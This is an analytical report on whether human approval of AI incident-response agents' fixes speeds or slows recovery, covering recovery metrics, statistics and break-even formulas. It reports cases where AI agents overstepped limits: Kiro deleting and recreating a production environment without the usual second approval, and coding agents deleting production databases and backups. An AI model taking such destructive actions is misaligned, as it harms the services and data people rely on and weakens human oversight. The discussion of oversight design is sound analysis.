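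Google's AI Operator, which handles minor incidents without approval, has run on thousands of incidents, but the same paper gives no recovery figure for it. Google has therefore published evidence that help with diagnosis speeds up recovery, but no evidence that removing approval does.

Meta reports a much larger gain from Diviner, an agent that investigates faults in the infrastructure behind the company's recommendations and advises people, who make every fix (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, *Diviner*, 2026). Across several thousand incidents, the median time from detection to mitigation was about a third as long when Diviner investigated as when it did not. Where experts had written diagnostic instructions for Diviner, assisted incidents took about 52% less time (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). Without such instructions, the reduction was 0 to 10%.

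The narrow interval makes chance an unlikely explanation for the 52%, but it doesn't allow for differences between the incidents. Nobody assigned Diviner at random, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that adoption, staffing or the mix of incidents might explain some of the gain. The mix could matter a great deal, because median mitigation times at Meta vary more than tenfold with the cause of the fault. Diviner also found the exact cause in only 45% of the investigations that Meta scored, and a useful direction in 60%. If it did nothing for the other 40%, the incidents it helped with must have ended far more than three times as fast to bring the overall median down to a third. Differences between the incidents probably explain some of that speedup.

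Ghosh and colleagues ran a fairer test of a narrower question. They tested a general-purpose AI agent on the same past incidents with and without Diviner's instructions and tools. With Diviner, the agent's score for finding the exact cause rose by 11 percentage points, and it finished in 52% less time. That figure happens to match the reduction in mitigation time, but it measures how long the agent ran, not how long an outage lasted.

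### Gains from agents that act alone

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works on networking at Microsoft Azure, reports the largest improvement, achieved by a group of AI agents that repair faults in a large cloud network. When the agents handled an incident without people, the time to resolve it fell about a hundredfold, from hours to minutes. They resolved over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories. They took unneeded action in under 5% of cases, none of which affected customers.

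The hundredfold gain is relative to a process in which people did the work, so it combines faster diagnosis, faster repair and the absence of approval. Removing approval may contribute very little. If people take 400 minutes to fix a fault and an agent acting alone takes 4, adding the mean approval wait of 7.6 minutes from the night-time example would raise the agent's time to 11.6 minutes. The company would still save about 388 of the 396 minutes, so removing approval would account for only about 2% of the gain. Those 7.6 minutes could still matter to a service that is allowed 17 minutes to recover.

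Malik's system could provide a better comparison. Its agents need approval for each kind of incident at first, then gain permission to act alone as their record improves. Comparing the same kinds of incident before and after the agents gain that permission would come much closer to showing how much approval delays recovery.

The 5% figure covers only actions taken when nothing needed doing. It excludes wrong repairs to real faults, which may do more harm.

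Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) says that the agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved autonomously. That figure measures how many incidents the agent resolved, not how quickly, and "up to" may mean that the rate was usually lower. The announcement doesn't give the severity of the incidents or what would have happened without the agent. The average is about 500 incidents per service, so most were presumably not major outages.

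None of these comparisons tests the same agent under different approval rules. They can help a company decide whether to use an agent, but they don't show how much time the company would save by letting the agent act before a human approves.

### How an accurate figure can mislead

An agent can appear to speed up recovery because its team gives it the easy incidents. Suppose a company has 60 easy incidents that last 20 minutes each and 40 hard ones that last 120, and it gives the agent 50 of the easy ones. If the agent doesn't change how long they last, its incidents average 20 minutes and the other 50 average 100, so it appears to cut recovery time by 80%.

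The same problem could affect *FixItFlow* (2026), which describes a system that writes troubleshooting guides from records of past incidents. Engineers mitigated incidents linked to a guide about 2.3 times faster than incidents without one. The guides may well help, but incidents that match a guide are also likely to be familiar, and familiar faults are quicker to fix.

Definitions of recovery vary too. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, lists four meanings of MTTR. "Mean time to repair" counts from when repair work begins, so it leaves out the approval wait if a company treats the agent's first action as the start of repair. "Mean time to recovery" counts from when the failure begins until users have service again, so it includes the wait.

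Even with a careful definition, reported recovery time can depend on how people fill in forms. According to GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, the software company measures from the start of customer impact to mitigation. If nobody recorded that start time, it uses the time when someone declared the incident, which is usually later and makes the outage look shorter. An agent that changed how often people recorded the start time would therefore change the reported recovery time, even if it had no effect on the outages themselves. GitLab's "MTTR" is also a median, although the "M" usually stands for "mean".

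Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 shows how much measures of one event can differ. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, core traffic began failing at about 11:20 UTC and was largely flowing normally by 14:30, about three hours and ten minutes later. That is an hour longer than the figure in Cloudflare's *Code Orange*. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025), a blog post using Cloudflare's public status page, puts the same incident at about 7 hours and 40 minutes. If a company used the status-page measure before it bought an agent and the post-mortem's measure afterwards, recovery would appear about 2.4 times faster.

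Counting trivial alerts can lower the average recovery time. If a company has ten outages of an hour each, its mean recovery time is 60 minutes. Suppose it then connects an agent that opens 90 minor alerts and closes each in two minutes. The mean falls to 7.8 minutes, although the ten outages last as long as before. Researchers usually screen out such events. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft and left out the lower severity levels to avoid "low signal events". A buyer should ask for results at each severity level, because an agent that closes half of all alerts may have resolved none of the serious outages.

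Harm that appears later often goes uncounted. AI Operator waits for a set period after a fix and stops if the alert has cleared. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop, but the fault may still be there. If an engineer spends 40 minutes repairing a memory leak properly, the company records one 40-minute outage. An agent that instead restarts the program, taking 5 minutes each time, might do so ten times before anyone finds the leak. Mean recovery time falls from 40 minutes to 5, while total downtime rises from 40 minutes to 50.

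### Why average recovery time is so noisy

A company that avoids all these mistakes can still reach the wrong conclusion by comparing its average recovery time before and after buying an agent, because a few very long incidents dominate the average.

Cloudflare's data shows how much one long incident can raise the average duration. Surfing Complexity counted 591 incidents in 2025, most of them fairly short. The longest, a minor compatibility problem that lasted about 18 days, added 44 minutes to the year's average by itself. The count already excluded billing problems, one of which had lasted 223 days. Including an incident that long would have added about nine hours.

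Davidovič tested whether a company could detect a real improvement in data like this. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, explains the method. Nash runs a public database of almost 10,000 incident reports. The simulation has five steps:

1. Take the recorded durations of a company's past incidents.
2. Split them at random into two equal groups.
3. Shorten every incident in one group by 10%, as if the company had bought a product that always worked.
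4. Calculate the average duration of each group and subtract the shortened group's average from the other.
5. Repeat this many times with new random splits, and count how often the improvement shows up.

Davidovič used data from three companies. The dataset sizes come from slides by Nash (2022), and the results come from *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, an article by Blameless, which makes incident-management software.

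| Company | Incidents in the data | Average appeared to get worse | Average improved by at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 (173 in 2019) | 38% of simulations | 49% |
| B | 350 (103 in 2019) | 40% | 50% |
| C | 2,186 (609 in 2019) | 20% | 64% |

The product worked on every incident in every simulation, but at two of the three companies, average recovery time still increased in about two in five simulations.

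For example, suppose that 99 of 100 incidents would normally last 30 minutes and one would last 3,000, and that the product shortens every incident by 10%. The incidents are split at random into two groups of 50, and the product is used on one group. If that group contains the long incident, it averages 80 minutes against 30 for the other group, and the product seems to have made recovery much slower. If the long incident is in the other group, the comparison is 27 minutes against 89, and the product seems to have cut recovery time by 70%. Both results are equally likely.

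Average recovery time can also improve by chance. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* quotes Davidovič's finding that the average became much shorter or longer in many simulations where the incidents had not changed. The post adds an invented example with 25 incidents a month, all drawn from the same distribution with a true average of 15 minutes. The monthly average started below 5 minutes, rose to about 12 in the third month, fell steadily until the eighth and then rose sharply in the twelfth. A manager could easily have credited a new agent with the five-month decline.

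Something similar may have happened in a real trial, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*. An Amazon team used an agent to help with 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks, without a comparison group. The average time to resolve automatic alarm tickets fell from 12.91 days in the third week to 0.67 days in the eighth, which the team suggested could be a sign that the agent worked. In the second half of the study, with the agent still running, the weekly average climbed back to 8.81 days. The average across all alarm tickets was about 4.2 days in the first half and 4.7 in the second, so the trial gives little reason to think that the agent shortened or lengthened incidents. The team later wished it had measured the time to diagnosis, which fewer outside factors affect.

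### How many incidents would be enough

Nash repeated Davidovič's experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies and got similar results, with the average appearing to get longer about a third of the time. Nash reports in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* that only one company, with thousands of incidents, came close to showing the true 10% gain, and even its results were sometimes wrong. Few companies have that many incidents, so most can't solve the problem by collecting more data.

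Surfing Complexity is more pessimistic. It cites a calculation by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, for a distribution in which a fifth of cases account for four fifths of the total. Estimating the average of such a distribution takes more than a billion times as many observations as estimating a bell curve's average with the same precision. The post acknowledges that it offers no evidence for its view that outage durations follow this general type of distribution. Davidovič's results look less discouraging, because the company with the most data got the wrong direction half as often as the others, although its incidents may also have varied less.

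A standard formula gives a rough idea of the numbers needed:

incidents per group = 7.84 × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ d²

s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, which measure how widely durations vary, and d is the true difference between the groups' average durations. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes the standard deviation is twice the average, which is plausible for outages but not taken from any of the datasets. The figures for medians also assume a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with many small values and a few very large ones.

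| True effect | Incidents per group, comparing averages | Incidents per group, comparing medians |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 5,700 | 3,600 |
| Half as long | 160 | 80 |

Google's reported gain of 10% is the same size as the one in Davidovič's simulation. Measuring a gain that small reliably would take many thousands of incidents, which Google may well have but most companies don't. A 50% reduction in recovery time is much easier to detect. Davidovič's result is therefore a good reason to ignore small improvements at small companies, but it doesn't rule out measuring large ones. The result concerns random noise, so it can't show whether Diviner's incidents were easier than the rest.

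Nash warns that medians can't reliably show changes in recovery time either. The table partly supports this, since detecting a 10% gain takes thousands of incidents even with the median. Nash suggests studying individual incidents in detail instead. Blameless recommends splitting incidents into categories, such as severity or the service affected. That leaves fewer incidents in each comparison, but it can help a great deal if incidents within a category are alike.

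Comparing only similar outages can greatly reduce the number needed to test whether removing approval speeds recovery. Suppose removing it saves 7.6 minutes per outage. If a company compares all its outages with and without approval, and recovery times have a standard deviation of two hours, it needs about 3,900 outages in each group to detect the saving. If it compares only one service's routine restarts, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, it needs about 60 in each group.

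### A test that changes only the approval

To measure how much waiting for approval delays recovery, a company should use the same agent throughout and decide at random which fixes need approval. It should first list the eligible actions, such as restarting a program that loses no data when it restarts, and leave out anything it would never let an agent do alone.

The best time to assign an incident to approve-first or act-first is when the agent's proposal is ready, and software should make the choice at random. The agent has finished its diagnosis by then, so any later difference between the groups comes from what happens to the proposal. In both groups, the company should page the engineer when the alert fires, so that someone is on the way if the fix fails. The test therefore can't measure the benefit of letting engineers sleep, but it avoids mixing that benefit with the effect of approval.

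A few rules keep the groups comparable:

- The software should randomise day and night incidents separately, because approval takes longer at night.
- All proposals for one outage should go into the same group. The Amazon team found that a single incident could produce several tickets, and it couldn't reliably identify the duplicates afterwards.
- An incident should stay in its original group even if the plan changes. If the company moved a case to the approve-first group whenever a safety check sent the action back for approval, the act-first group would keep only the safer ones.
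- The clock should run from the first failed user requests until requests succeed again, and the company should take both times from monitoring data, not from the agent's report.

The company then needs to compare the median recovery time, total downtime and number of wrong fixes. Reporting only one could hide an important result, as these invented figures for 100 incidents in each group show. The agent is wrong five times in each group, and approvers catch three of the five.

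| | Approve-first | Act-first |
|---|---|---|
| Right fixes | 95 outages of 12 minutes | 95 outages of 4 minutes |
| Wrong fixes that the approver stops | 3 outages of 40 minutes | None |
| Wrong fixes that the agent carries out | 2 outages of 300 minutes | 5 outages of 300 minutes |
| Median recovery time | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total downtime | 1,860 minutes | 1,880 minutes |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that letting the agent act first cut the median recovery time by two thirds. Yet total downtime is slightly higher because of three extra five-hour outages, which don't affect the median.

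Total downtime is just as noisy as the average, since it is the average multiplied by the number of incidents. In this example, one more or one fewer wrong fix would change the total by far more than the 20-minute difference between the groups. The company should therefore review each of the longest outages and ask whether approval, or the lack of it, made them longer. It can also report the share of outages that ended within the service's allowance, such as 17 minutes, because one extremely long outage counts only once in that figure. GitLab uses a similar measure, the share of serious incidents mitigated within 30 minutes.

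A week or two after each incident, an engineer who doesn't know which group it belonged to should also judge whether the fix was wrong. By then, recurring faults and missing data will have had time to appear. The engineer should review refused proposals too, in case some of them were right. Serious wrong fixes may be so rare that a test large enough to measure speed is far too small to prove the agent safe.

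Many companies won't have even 60 suitable incidents in each group. They can still estimate the time saved by taking each outage in which the approver accepted a correct fix and subtracting the measured approval wait from the recovery time. This compares each outage with a shorter version of itself, so differences between outages don't obscure the result. This method doesn't measure how much damage wrong fixes would have done without an approver, so they also have to examine the agent's wrong proposals one by one.

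Large vendors could run much better tests. Microsoft, for example, could randomly assign routine fixes on its own services to Review or Autonomous mode and publish the results by incident severity. A customer considering Autonomous mode would learn more from those results than from the share of incidents the agent has closed.

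## Calculating when approval is worth the wait

A randomised test measures the costs and benefits of approval together, but few companies have enough incidents to run one. The others can estimate the balance from four numbers:

- p, the chance that a proposal is wrong
- d, the approver's catch rate
- H, the extra downtime from carrying out a wrong fix instead of stopping it
- W, the mean approval wait

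### The break-even rule

Approval adds W minutes to every outage. It saves time only when the proposal is wrong and the approver stops it, which happens in a share p × d of cases and avoids H minutes each time. Approval therefore reduces total downtime when:

p × d × H > W

H includes the time to notice that the wrong fix has failed, undo it and repair any damage. It excludes the time to repair the original fault, because that repair is needed whether or not the wrong fix ran. H might be one minute for a pointless restart, but it could be many hours for a switch to a corrupted backup.

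*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar formula. It breaks expected loss into the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the loss. Approval lowers the second, because a refused fix does no harm. The formula assumes that the level of automation doesn't change how often the system fails. This assumption might not hold for an operations agent if engineers who stop reviewing its proposals also stop correcting its instructions.

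Dividing W by p × d gives the break-even value of H. The table uses the 7.6-minute mean wait from the night-time example.

| Chance that a proposal is wrong | Approver catches 20% | Approver catches 50% | Approver catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,900 min | 760 min | 475 min |
| 10% | 380 min | 152 min | 95 min |
| 30% | 127 min | 51 min | 32 min |

If one proposal in ten is wrong and the approver catches half of those, approval is worth the wait only when a wrong fix adds more than 152 minutes of downtime, or about two and a half hours. If the approver catches only a fifth, the threshold rises to 380 minutes. If the agent is wrong only 2% of the time and the approver catches half its mistakes, the threshold is 760 minutes, or nearly 13 hours. The catch rates are assumptions, because the experiments on tired and hurried people don't provide a rate for engineers.

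The length of the wait matters just as much. With an engineer already at the keyboard on a night shift, the mean wait is three minutes, which cuts the 152-minute figure to 60. Making a woken engineer wait 20 minutes before deciding raises the figure from 152 to 412 minutes, unless the extra time also improves the catch rate.

### When the approver refuses a good fix

Approvers also make the opposite mistake. Let f be the chance that an approver refuses a correct fix, and C the extra downtime before someone reconsiders it or finds another. Correct proposals make up a share 1 − p of the total, so the rule becomes:

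p × d × H > W + (1 − p) × f × C

If an approver refuses 5% of correct fixes and each refusal prolongs the outage by an hour, refusals add 0.9 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.7 minutes to the average outage when p is 10%. This raises the total downtime added by approval to 10.3 minutes. If the approver catches half the wrong fixes, the break-even value of H rises from 152 to 206 minutes.

A more suspicious approver is therefore not always better. If the same approver caught 70% of wrong fixes but refused 15% of correct ones, the extra refusals would add another 5.4 minutes per outage. The change would be worthwhile only if a wrong fix added more than 270 minutes.

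*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a general version of this calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It accounts for missed failures and false alarms by both, the harm or benefit of each outcome, and how common failures are. A company therefore needs to record its approvers' mistakes as well as the bad fixes they stopped.

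### Why a hollow review can be the worst choice

Suppose 10% of proposals are wrong and each wrong fix adds 300 minutes of downtime. Without approval, wrong fixes add an average of 30 minutes per incident. A careful three-minute review that catches half of them cuts that average to 15 minutes but adds a 7.6-minute wait.

Suppose approvers get into the habit of deciding in 30 seconds, and their catch rate falls to 10%. The mean wait falls by only 2.5 minutes, to 5.1 minutes, because the engineer still has to wake up and reach the laptop.

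| Arrangement | Mean loss from wrong fixes | Mean wait | Total | Compared with no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 30.0 min | 0 | 30.0 min | – |
| Careful review | 15.0 min | 7.6 min | 22.6 min | Gains 7.4 min |
| Hollow review | 27.0 min | 5.1 min | 32.1 min | Loses 2.1 min |

The hurried review takes two thirds as long as the careful one but provides only a fifth of the benefit. A company that tracked only approval time would count the hurried review as an improvement.

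A 30-second review would be better than a careful one if engineers could still catch more than 42% of wrong fixes, perhaps because the proposal showed the right evidence clearly. Between 17% and 42%, the quick review would be worse than a careful one but better than no approval. Below 17%, the company would do better to let the agent act without waking an engineer for approval.

The ranking also depends on H, the harm a wrong fix does. With these catch rates, the hollow review is the worst of the three options when H is between about 63 and 510 minutes. Below that range, the careful review is the worst because a wrong fix does too little harm to justify the wait. Above it, having no approval is the worst because stopping even one wrong fix in ten is worth the wait.

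The result also depends on the agent's reliability. If only 5% of its proposals were wrong, the average loss would be 15 minutes without approval and 15.1 minutes with careful review. Careful review, which saved 7.4 minutes with the less reliable agent, would then make almost no difference.

### What a wrong fix has cost

A disputed outage at Amazon provides one figure for H. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, failed in part of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed the Kiro coding assistant, not the read-only agent that Kiro's team uses to diagnose outages, to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the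 newspaper that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

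The two accounts differ more on blame than on what happened. In a Reuters report carried by The Standard, Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration of its own. If the interruption lasted 13 hours, H was 780 minutes, just above the break-even figure for an agent that is wrong 2% of the time and an approver who catches half its mistakes.

The 780 minutes may not be typical, because the case became news for going badly. Losing a spending report for 13 hours also does much less harm than losing a checkout for that long. Neither account says that Cost Explorer was down before Kiro acted. If it was still working, waiting for a second person would have added no downtime, and approval would have been worthwhile even with a low catch rate. It is also unclear from the accounts whether a second person would have spotted the mistake.

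In another case at Amazon, the AI's advice did go through a person. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents on the company's retail website in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to Amazon, only one involved AI tools, and in that one an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Neither source says that this was the six-hour outage, so it provides no value for H, but it shows that an engineer can miss a wrong recommendation.

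In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users of AI coding tools had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They rated 326 as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. People are more likely to report a deleted database than a brief delay, so these figures overstate the severity of the average mistake, and they can't show how often agents fail. They suggest that a company shouldn't base H on harmless restarts alone.

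H also depends on what the company can recover. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases in which coding agents deleted production databases. In all three, something the agent could not reach saved the data. At DataTalks.Club, the agent also deleted the automatic backups, and the data was restored a day later only because Amazon's support staff had another copy. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so the agent deleted both at once, but the hosting provider restored the data from its own backups.

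In their own experiment, Kaya and colleagues let small AI models work on several kinds of database with default settings. Cassandra automatically saves a copy before emptying or deleting a table, so mistakes caused no permanent loss in 432 trials. Valkey permanently lost original data in 11% of trials, partly because of how the researchers had set it up. In a separate test without AI models, they ran 22 typical mistakes on four other databases, and the vendors' minimum backup setups recovered all the protected data. A company could therefore reduce H by improving its backups, without lengthening the approval wait.

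In at least one in five damaging trials in the same experiment, the agent left no usable report of its actions, usually because it ran out of steps before writing one. Engineers would have had to reconstruct those actions before starting repairs.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks are another way to estimate how often agents propose wrong fixes. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, injected five kinds of fault into a test version of a social network, with 100 trials of each. When a language model carried out its own fixes directly, the service recovered within five minutes in 64% of trials. The fixes degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy, but that figure counts damaged services rather than wrong fixes, so it can't be used as p. The 36% of trials without recovery in that time give a closer estimate, though the model was about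 as capable as GPT-4 and current agents should do better.

Their system, GuardedAct, first tries each fix in a simulated copy of the network and sends risky ones to a person. It raised recovery to 87.4% and cut the damage to 5.2% of healthy services. It decides whom to ask using this score:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the disruption the simulation predicts, Bmax is the largest disruption predicted for any fix considered in the same incident, and r is how easily people can reverse that type of fix, on a scale from 0 to 1. GuardedAct acts alone if the score is at least 0.6.

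A restart has an r of 0.1, so it goes to a person if its predicted disruption is more than 44% of the largest. Undoing a configuration change has an r of 0.9, so its score never falls below 0.9 and no one reviews it, however many services it might disrupt. The score compares each fix with the alternatives, so the least dangerous option can look safe even when all are dangerous. The score approximates H but ignores p. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct could still carry out a fix that looks safe but is aimed at the wrong service.

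A separate experiment on Train Ticket, a model of a railway-booking system, covers more of the rule. The software in the experiment scores each fix on three risks: how far it could disrupt other services, how hard it would be to undo, and how uncertain the software is about it. The first two correspond to H and the third to p. Each risk has its own limit, so a low score on one can't offset a high score on another. Combining the three risks into a single score raised the rate of wrong fixes by 36%.

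In one incident, part of the network lost contact with the payment service. A restart seemed to fit the fault best but might have corrupted payments in progress, so it exceeded the limit for irreversibility. The software drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

When the software sent about a third of decisions to people, its wrong-fix rate was 11.4% and its mean recovery time was 128 seconds. Four other methods that sent decisions to people equally often had wrong-fix rates of 13.8 to 14.8% and recovery times of 137 to 142 seconds.

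These times seem to include very little waiting for human help. If a third of incidents had waited 7.6 minutes for a person, the waiting alone would have added more than 150 seconds to the mean. GuardedAct has the same problem, since 35% of fixes went to people but the mean recovery time was only 61.4 seconds. Either the simulated helpers responded almost at once or the averages left out the incidents they handled.

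A company can add the missing wait for approval to the Train Ticket results. Moving from the loosest to the strictest setting in that experiment raised the share of decisions sent to people from 18.4% to 48.2% and lowered wrong fixes from 16.2% to 7.8%. Per hundred incidents, that is about 30 more requests and 8 fewer wrong fixes. At 7.6 minutes per request, the added wait would be about 27 minutes for every wrong fix prevented. Approval for those decisions would therefore be worth the wait if a wrong fix added more than 27 minutes of downtime, compared with 152 minutes when a person reviews everything and the agent is wrong 10% of the time. If real approvers prevented only half as many wrong fixes, the threshold would be 54 minutes, still much lower than 152, so choosing which proposals to review can matter more than shortening the wait.

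### Losses that minutes don't measure

The rule gives a minute of waiting the same weight as a minute of damage, but one is often worse than the other. Suppose a fault makes 5% of requests fail, and a wrong fix would stop all of them for 30 minutes. Because 30 minutes is far below the 152-minute threshold, the rule favors acting without approval. Weighting each minute by the share of requests that fail favors waiting instead. A 7.6-minute wait then does as much harm as 0.38 minutes of complete outage, while approval that stops one wrong fix in every 20 proposals prevents an average of about 1.5 minutes of complete outage per proposal.

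The damage may also affect other services. In GuardedAct's memory-leak tests, the language model, acting directly, restarted a program and disrupted three others that depended on it. A team that counts only its own downtime would leave this disruption out of H, even though it would still harm the company as a whole.

Permanent loss has no natural value in minutes, but pricing both the loss and the wait in money can help. For example, a database switch may restore service immediately but permanently lose four minutes of customers' orders. If an outage costs £500 a minute, a 7.6-minute wait costs £3,800. With p at 10% and d at 50%, approval is worth the wait when a wrong fix costs more than £76,000, including lost orders, refunds and repair work. Some losses, such as medical records that nobody can recreate, have no sensible price, and a company should decide separately about fixes that risk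 them.

### Rare disasters

An average gives little weight to a disaster that almost never happens. If one proposal in 50,000 would shut a company down for two weeks, or 20,160 minutes, the expected loss is about 0.4 minutes per proposal. An approver who catches half of such mistakes saves an average of 0.2 minutes per proposal. Under the rule, a 7.6-minute wait would not be worthwhile, even if the company could not survive the two weeks.

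*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) distinguishes minimising expected harm from guaranteeing a minimum chance of detecting an error when a disruption occurs. The guarantee can require more human checking than minimising expected harm would, because it applies however unlikely the disruption is. A survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), similarly proposes forbidding any corrective action that breaks a fixed safety limit, even if it would do well on average.

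The chance of a disaster is also hard to estimate from a good record. If an agent makes 500 proposals without a disastrous one, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, an approver who catches half of the disastrous proposals would save an average of 60 minutes per proposal, about eight times the 7.6 minutes lost to waiting. The plausible saving would fall below that only after about 4,000 proposals without a disaster. Such a record can mislead because, as *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) explains, the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successes, while the harm from failure is sudden and hard to reverse.

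### Repeated mistakes and unusual incidents

The basic rule treats each proposal as a separate event, but an agent may make the same mistake on many systems at once. Suppose 40 services share a faulty setting, and the agent has a 10% chance of choosing a wrong fix that would add ten minutes of downtime to each. If each fix is reviewed separately, an approver who catches half of such mistakes saves an average of 0.5 minutes per service, which doesn't justify waking anyone. If a single refusal stops the fix everywhere, the approver saves an average of 20 minutes across the 40 services for one 7.6-minute wait.

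The chance of a wrong fix also varies between incidents, and the harm may vary with it. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents to handle many faults successfully, then meet one too complex for them and make it worse before any person joins. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Although this is only a prediction, it gives good reason to expect H to be largest where p is highest.

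For example, suppose that a company has 90 routine incidents and 10 unusual ones, and its approvers catch half of all wrong fixes.

| | Routine | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 90 | 10 |
| Chance that the proposal is wrong | 2% | 50% |
| Extra downtime from a wrong fix | 30 min | 500 min |
| Downtime that approval prevents, in total | 27 min | 1,250 min |
| Time spent waiting, in total | 684 min | 76 min |

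Asking for approval only in the ten unusual incidents would save a net 1,174 minutes, more than twice the 517 saved by the company's policy of requiring approval in every incident. The company would have to recognise the unusual incidents in advance, but it would still do better than under its current policy if it picked out at least five of the ten. Approvers may also catch fewer mistakes in unusual incidents, because those are harder to understand. Even at a catch rate of 10%, approval in those ten incidents would save 250 minutes in exchange for 76 minutes of waiting.

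The engineers' workload complicates the choice. The Train Ticket software sent fewer decisions to engineers as their workload rose, from 27.8% at half of the maximum load to 2.8% at 80%. Busy engineers take longer to respond and probably check less carefully, so sending them fewer decisions makes sense if nothing else changes. But engineers are often busiest during a large, unfamiliar outage, when the agent is more likely to be wrong and its mistakes can do the most damage.

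## Choosing between waiting, a time limit and acting first

The break-even rule compares asking a person with not asking, but a team has other options. It can approve a type of fix weeks in advance, give people a few minutes to object before the agent acts, or let the agent limit the damage while somebody wakes up and chooses the repair. These options differ in how long they delay a correct fix, how many wrong fixes a person can stop, and how much harm the remaining wrong fixes do.

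In the 1970s, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, ranked these options on a ten-level scale. At level five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At level six, the supervisor has a limited time to veto it, and at level seven the machine acts and then informs the supervisor. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, reproduce the scale and object that it leaves open how the supervisor should decide when to step in.

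### Waiting for an answer

Approve-first has a mean wait of 7.6 minutes in the night-time example, but a person has a chance to stop every wrong fix before it does harm. It fails when nobody answers. The approval step offered by Elastic, which sells monitoring software, waits indefinitely by default. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* warns that paused requests can pile up unseen, and recommends a list that shows the age, owner and severity of each.

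A late approval can also be dangerous. If an engineer opens a 3:51 a.m. proposal at 8 a.m., the evidence is four hours old and the fault may have changed. Elastic addresses this with a deadline, after which the request lapses and nothing runs. Its example uses 30 minutes, but it suggests that a traffic shift during an outage may need a decision within minutes, while approval for maintenance can stay valid for hours. A lapsed request leaves the service down, so the system should also start a new investigation and page someone else when the deadline passes.

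Elastic places the pause just before the first step that could do harm, so the agent has already gathered its evidence when the engineer arrives. The request should state the exact action, its effects, and what happens if the engineer declines or does nothing. An engineer needs to know whether ignoring the request will leave the checkout down or let the agent restart it in four minutes.

### Approving a type of action in advance

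A team can also approve some actions before an outage happens. Its engineers might agree that the agent may restart prod-api one copy at a time, at most twice an hour, whenever memory use passes 90%. The agent then doesn't have to wait for approval during the outage, and the reviewers are rested and have time to work out what a restart could break. However, they can't check the agent's diagnosis, because the outage hasn't happened yet. Approval in advance can therefore stop fixes that are dangerous whatever the cause, but it can't stop the agent from applying a fix that looks safe but addresses the wrong fault.

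Conditions on an agent's permission to act first can apply some of the reviewers' judgement while they are asleep. Google Cloud's two examples are a ban on global restarts during peak traffic and a requirement that two people approve certain commands.

Research on ordinary software releases gives some support for reviewing changes earlier. *Streamlining change approval*, from Google Cloud's DORA research programme, reports that approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, slowed delivery, with no evidence that it made changes less likely to fail. Slow approval also tends to make teams release larger batches less often, which DORA linked to more failures. DORA recommends that colleagues review each change during development, with automated tests and monitoring to catch what they miss.

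An earlier analysis in the book *Accelerate* (2018), quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, used survey data from 2014 to 2017. In that data, external approval correlated with worse performance at restoring service, but not with the share of changes that failed.

These are large surveys. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a report by Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, draws on six years of research and more than 31,000 professionals. But companies with unreliable systems may add approvals because their changes keep failing, which could hide a real benefit of approval. An on-call engineer who runs the service is also more like the colleague DORA recommends as a reviewer than the distant board it criticises. The findings are therefore a good reason not to send an agent's proposals to a senior manager who doesn't know the system, but much weaker evidence against asking the on-call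 engineer.

DORA also advises against adding heavier approvals in response to outages. After the failures on Amazon's retail website in early 2026, the company reportedly planned to have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune it had no such requirement. Disagreement about what the rule is can also hurt performance. In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents with a clear change process were 1.8 times more likely to belong to the best-performing group.

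### A veto window

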